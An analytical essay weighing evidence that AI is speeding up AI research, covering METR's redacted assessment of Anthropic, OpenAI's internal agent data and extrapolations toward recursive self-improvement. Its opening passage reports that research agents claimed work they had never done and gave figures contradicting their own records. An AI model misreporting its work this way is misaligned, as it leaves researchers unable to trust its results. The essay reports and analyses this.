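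*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and newer test that covers other sciences. It uses 15 open problems from scientists, most of them at US national laboratories, who also set the conditions for a good answer. Nine agents each wrote a paper on every problem, with no time limit, and none of the 135 papers met all the conditions. An integrity check failed 114 of them, most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. GPT-6 Astra passed this check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed.

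The check is strict because a single failed item fails the whole paper. GPT-6 Astra also did the grading, so part of its lead could come from favouring its own work. Kirgis and colleagues found no comparable misreporting in their two papers. Their main agent was told to double-check its helpers, and it caught five false or misrepresented results, so some of the difference may depend on how people organise the agents. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), no system passed more than 46 of 168 attempts at physics research, and its reviewers blamed weak reasoning and intuition more than errors of execution.

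Many of the errors that Lee and colleagues found were detectable because the agents' code and records contradicted their papers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of a more serious problem in research that is hard to check, where people and AI systems may both fail to notice that a convincing result is wrong. More agents would not help if they all missed the same error.

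How much these weaknesses would slow AI progress depends on what share of it comes from open-ended research, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know that share. If most progress comes from raising well-defined scores, the speedrun and the alignment experiment are the better guides. If it depends on new approaches, such as the invention of reasoning models, poor judgement could be one of the weak links that the economists' models describe. The speedrun's history suggests that even scored problems come to need original ideas. Its early records mostly used known techniques, while later ones relied increasingly on inventions. METR estimates that an invention took about eight times as much work as a known technique for each 1% gain in speed, but this relies on an AI judge's estimates of effort, which METR considers very speculative.

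## What has been observed inside the AI companies

Tests on selected problems give only weak evidence of how much AI helps with the research that produces the next model. The companies have records of that research, and in the second half of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders see some of them. The most thorough study is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

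METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, leaving out particularly sensitive topics. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's list of the records it saw, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, algorithmic efficiency over time and spending on running AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive to share even with METR.

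The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the past relationship between the index and METR's time horizon still holds, this faster growth cuts the horizon's doubling time almost in half.

The estimate varies with the choice of models and method.

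| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times |
| METR, main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5–2.8) |
| METR, other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 to 3 plausible) |

METR's main figure is higher than Anthropic's because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, which finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at the public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The best evidence for a lasting acceleration therefore comes from models that nobody outside Anthropic and METR could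 check.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older models may have scored below their real ability, which would make the recent rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with other developers misleading. These explanations have opposite implications, and METR doesn't choose between them.

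METR limits its overall judgement to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's own team disagreed about some of the findings. According to Infobae, METR also cautions that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the apparent acceleration is a return to normal.

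There are also reasons to take the result seriously. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but compute could have kept growing at its old rate throughout. Anthropic was still adding computers and people, so its record can't show whether the acceleration would continue without these additions.

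Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If this means 80% of the extra 0.9 in a 1.9-times acceleration, AI contributed 0.72 and other causes 0.18. Without AI, Anthropic would then have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI multiplied that rate by a further 1.6. Dividing the acceleration on a logarithmic scale gives nearly the same rate without AI, 1.14 times. The result depends more on the size of the total acceleration than on how it is divided. If the total was 1.3 times, the rate without AI would be 1.06, and if it was 3 times, the rate would be 1.4.

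This calculation also mixes two periods. The 1.9 is an average over the year from October 2025, but the 80% applies to October 2026, and METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. If AI's share of the acceleration had climbed steadily from 20% to 80% over that year, its average share would have been 50%, and progress without AI would have averaged 1.45 times the old rate.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also give other causes more weight. According to Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding and METR's could both be partly right, since money also buys training data, researchers and computers for experiments. METR had figures for several of these inputs, but outsiders can't see how it weighed them.

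METR heard that AI sped up research at Anthropic primarily by assisting researchers, not through contributions it made entirely by itself, though METR saw signs that such contributions would soon play a larger role. In a response reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

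METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as more detailed information came in, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

### What Anthropic kept back

METR wrote about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. The public can read the benchmark result and METR's conclusions, but has to trust METR about much of the evidence linking them.

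Besides objecting to the redactions, Salvaggio describes the assessment as commissioned by Anthropic, calls METR an organisation with close ties to the industry it monitors, and points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. He also doubts the benchmarks, because developers now train models by rewarding answers that a program can verify, and the index consists of tests with such answers. Models may be getting better at what the tests measure without gaining the other abilities that self-improvement would need.

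"Commissioned" is accurate in that Anthropic began the process and controlled what the public could see. But METR doesn't accept payment for its work, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes, although Anthropic gave METR free use of its models. A German translation of METR's summary, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, adds that METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk freely, so Anthropic could withhold evidence but not change those conclusions. Salvaggio's point about benchmarks is harder to answer, and METR makes much the same point when it restricts its finding to well-specified tasks.

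McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive. He also says that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. The conflict is real, because the most convincing evidence of acceleration would also be the most useful to competitors, but the redactions still leave the public poorly placed to check METR's work. McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

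Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from other numbers in the private version. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. "Less than twofold" can therefore be true and still give the wrong impression, although an understatement doesn't fit a simple story in which Anthropic exaggerates its progress to attract investors.

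### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI has published more of its data than Anthropic has, but no outsider has examined OpenAI's records as METR examined Anthropic's. In the first report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks without human help.

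| Estimated human working time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Fitting METR's logistic curve to these four numbers gives between 1.5 and 2.8 doublings, or one every two and a half to four and a half months. That is close to METR's own trend for recent models, even though these tasks come from everyday work rather than a benchmark.

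The calculation assumes that researchers gave the agents similar tasks in both months. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that they may not have, because staff may change what they delegate as the models improve. Suppose that agents complete 80% of routine tasks and 20% of difficult ones. If 5% of the delegated tasks are routine, the overall success rate is 23%. If 43% are routine, it is 46%, although the agents are no better than before. Researchers could equally give the agents harder problems as they come to trust them, and the success rate would then understate the improvement.

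Success also varies widely by type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 72% of those that involved answering technical questions. The rate was 35% for launching a training run, 29% for building environments in which to train and test models, and 25% for writing the software that runs finished models.

Naam's less favourable finding, from the same records, is that the 80% horizon at OpenAI has grown far more slowly than METR's trend. He puts that horizon at 16 minutes, after allowing for vague instructions and faulty tools. He puts it at nine minutes at Google, which has begun to publish similar data. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

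Both results can be right, because they depend on different tasks. An 80% success rate is very sensitive to failures on short, easy tasks. If 15% of tasks were too vague for anyone to complete, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and improvements on long tasks would hardly affect the result. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, but it requires guessing which failures were the agent's fault. His figures are a good guide to how far researchers can leave an agent unsupervised, but a weaker guide to how fast its abilities are growing.

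### Who had the ideas

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had come from, and the researchers credited people with most of them. Safety and post-training researchers credited people with all the main ideas, although models had helped carry them out. (Post-training covers the stages after a model's initial training on text.) Pretraining researchers had developed some of their ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one reported that Codex had suggested important ideas.

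This matches the pattern in OpenAI's September data. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents were used more at every stage of research between January and August, but still rarely for high-level planning. People chose the priorities and left a growing part of the resulting work to agents. The researchers still consider themselves better than agents at picking promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One pretraining researcher was confident of being better at choosing ideas, but not at all sure that this would last.

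People in such interviews may overrate their own part in a success, and it can be hard to tell who came up with an idea after weeks of exchanges with an agent. But the interviewees' employer had announced an automated research intern two months earlier, and they had little reason to play down what the agents did.

### Why activity overstates progress

At OpenAI, the use of agents has grown far faster than any of the results the company has measured. In mid-August, the median researcher used just over $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. By October, the median was $2,400, and the top tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day. Agents were then working the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, up from 0.5.

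Agents' working time has increased 11-fold, but measured progress has so far changed only modestly. If research output had grown in proportion to working time, models should have improved several times as fast. On OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% more than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 for the period since late 2024. However, the two indices are not identical, and work done in October can only show up in later models.

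Counts of code have the same weakness. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026. If a team still writes 1,000 lines a week, as it did before, and Claude adds another 4,000, Claude's share is 80%. The extra lines might be valuable experiments, or they might be tests that nobody needed. Even if Claude had taken over work that people used to do, the gain would depend on how much of their time that work had taken. If writing code took 30% of researchers' time and AI reduced this to nothing, they would get through their work about 1.4 times as fast.

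OpenAI reported that code per contributor had risen several-fold compared with the years before 2025, but cautioned that more lines of code don't necessarily mean more research progress, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Both the agent's output and the corrections count as activity.

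The researchers' own estimates are higher still. In informal Slack polls at Anthropic, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, their estimate with Claude Mythos 5 was about half that. METR regards these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought, and because a productivity gain for one person doesn't produce an equal gain for the company.

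METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in its review of the company's February risk report. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, its coarse answer options and the way it framed the question. In its own survey work, METR says the main difficulty is that people cannot answer complex quantitative questions accurately. The clearest example is its 2025 trial, in which programmers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

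A person can also honestly report a large gain from AI and still contribute little more. If AI makes half of an employee's work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the employee finishes all of it in 54% of the time, a speed-up of 1.8 times. An employee asked in passing about AI will tend to think of the half that got faster.

OpenAI took a less direct approach, asking 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers, to separate questions, were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its compute. If six people with agents are worth as much as ten without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is much closer to the results of METR's surveys of technical workers than to the 12-fold gain from Anthropic's polls. The answers may understate the value of AI, because few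 people like to give up colleagues and respondents may have assumed they could fall back on older agents. But unlike asking for a multiplier, asking about a trade makes people compare AI with something whose value they know.

### What is missing without a control group

All of these records describe companies where many things changed at once. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a new high in August. Use of Codex had risen, but so had the available compute, which allows more experiments with or without agents. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI had no controlled comparison and that its September success rates excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes.

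No company has a control group of similar research teams that worked over the same months without AI, and none is likely to withhold AI from part of its staff for a year to create one. METR therefore has to compare Anthropic with its own past, which assumes that the old rate would have continued without AI. A new source of training data or a few exceptional hires could also have raised the rate. METR looked for such causes and tried to exclude their effects, but its estimate of 80% is still a judgement rather than a measurement.

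Comparing people within a company doesn't solve the problem either. If the heaviest users of agents produce the best results, the agents may be making them more productive, or the best researchers may be getting the largest budgets. METR lists selection effects like this as the usual weakness of observational evidence. Such evidence is cheap and plentiful, and it covers a far wider range of real work than any experiment. It can establish that AI now does a great deal of the work in these companies, but it is much less suited to showing how fast progress would have been had AI not done that work.

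### From a faster pace to an explosion

Ajeya Cotra draws the most ambitious conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), arguing that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Cotra argues that algorithms must have improved more than twice as fast, because progress also depends on training compute, whose growth did not speed up. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so a threefold gain requires nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra arrives at a labour boost of about tenfold and notes that it agrees surprisingly well with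 the 12-fold figure from the Slack polls.

Her result depends heavily on the starting number, which makes the agreement less impressive. The table follows her first two steps, assuming that algorithms used to account for 60% of progress and that AI caused the whole acceleration.

| Overall acceleration | Algorithms improve faster by | Labour boost required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
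| 2 times | 2.7 times | 7 times |
| 3 times | 4.3 times | 19 times |

METR would not be surprised by any of these accelerations. Its calculation can give anything from 2 to 19, so it is consistent with most survey results. These include the 1.7 that OpenAI's headcount question implies, if the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range. Cotra calls the figure very uncertain.

She then asks what would happen if the acceleration compounded, and finds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The year that METR studied doesn't show whether it will compound, because METR only compared one average rate with another. That comparison is consistent with three scenarios in which Anthropic now makes as much progress each year as it used to make in two. In the first, the pace doubles again with every two years' worth of progress, so the next doubling takes a year,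 the one after it six months and the one after that three, and the pace becomes infinite within two years. In the second, each doubling takes twice as much progress as the last, so the pace doubles once a year. In the third, AI has already taken over most of what it can do, and the pace may stay where it is.

Naam offers another explanation for much of the acceleration Cotra starts from: Anthropic was catching up with its competitors. A company that starts behind can adopt methods others have already proved. Epoch AI's record partly supports him, because the best public score rose at a steady pace while Anthropic's models drew level with OpenAI's. But catching up can't explain further gains once a company is in front. If Anthropic's unreleased models are well ahead of everything public, his explanation will get weaker as they come out.

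Anthropic defines a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. To meet it, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than compute or other inputs. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. The 1.9 estimate is slightly below two, but its confidence interval includes values above and below two. If progress was unusually slow in 2024 and 2025, the years METR uses for comparison, Anthropic's baseline is also higher than METR's. OpenAI reports indicators of the same process but states that this should not be read as an intention to pursue full recursive self-improvement.

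Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. The share was under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August, based on ratings by the company's own models. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and nearly automates it by the end of that year. Such dates depend on the curve chosen. A straight line from 1% in February through 26% in August reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later, while a logistic curve through the same points reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% by early 2027. Two points can't show which curve is right, which is the S-curve problem again with even less data. The last few per cent may also include choosing what to work on, which researchers at both companies still mostly do themselves.
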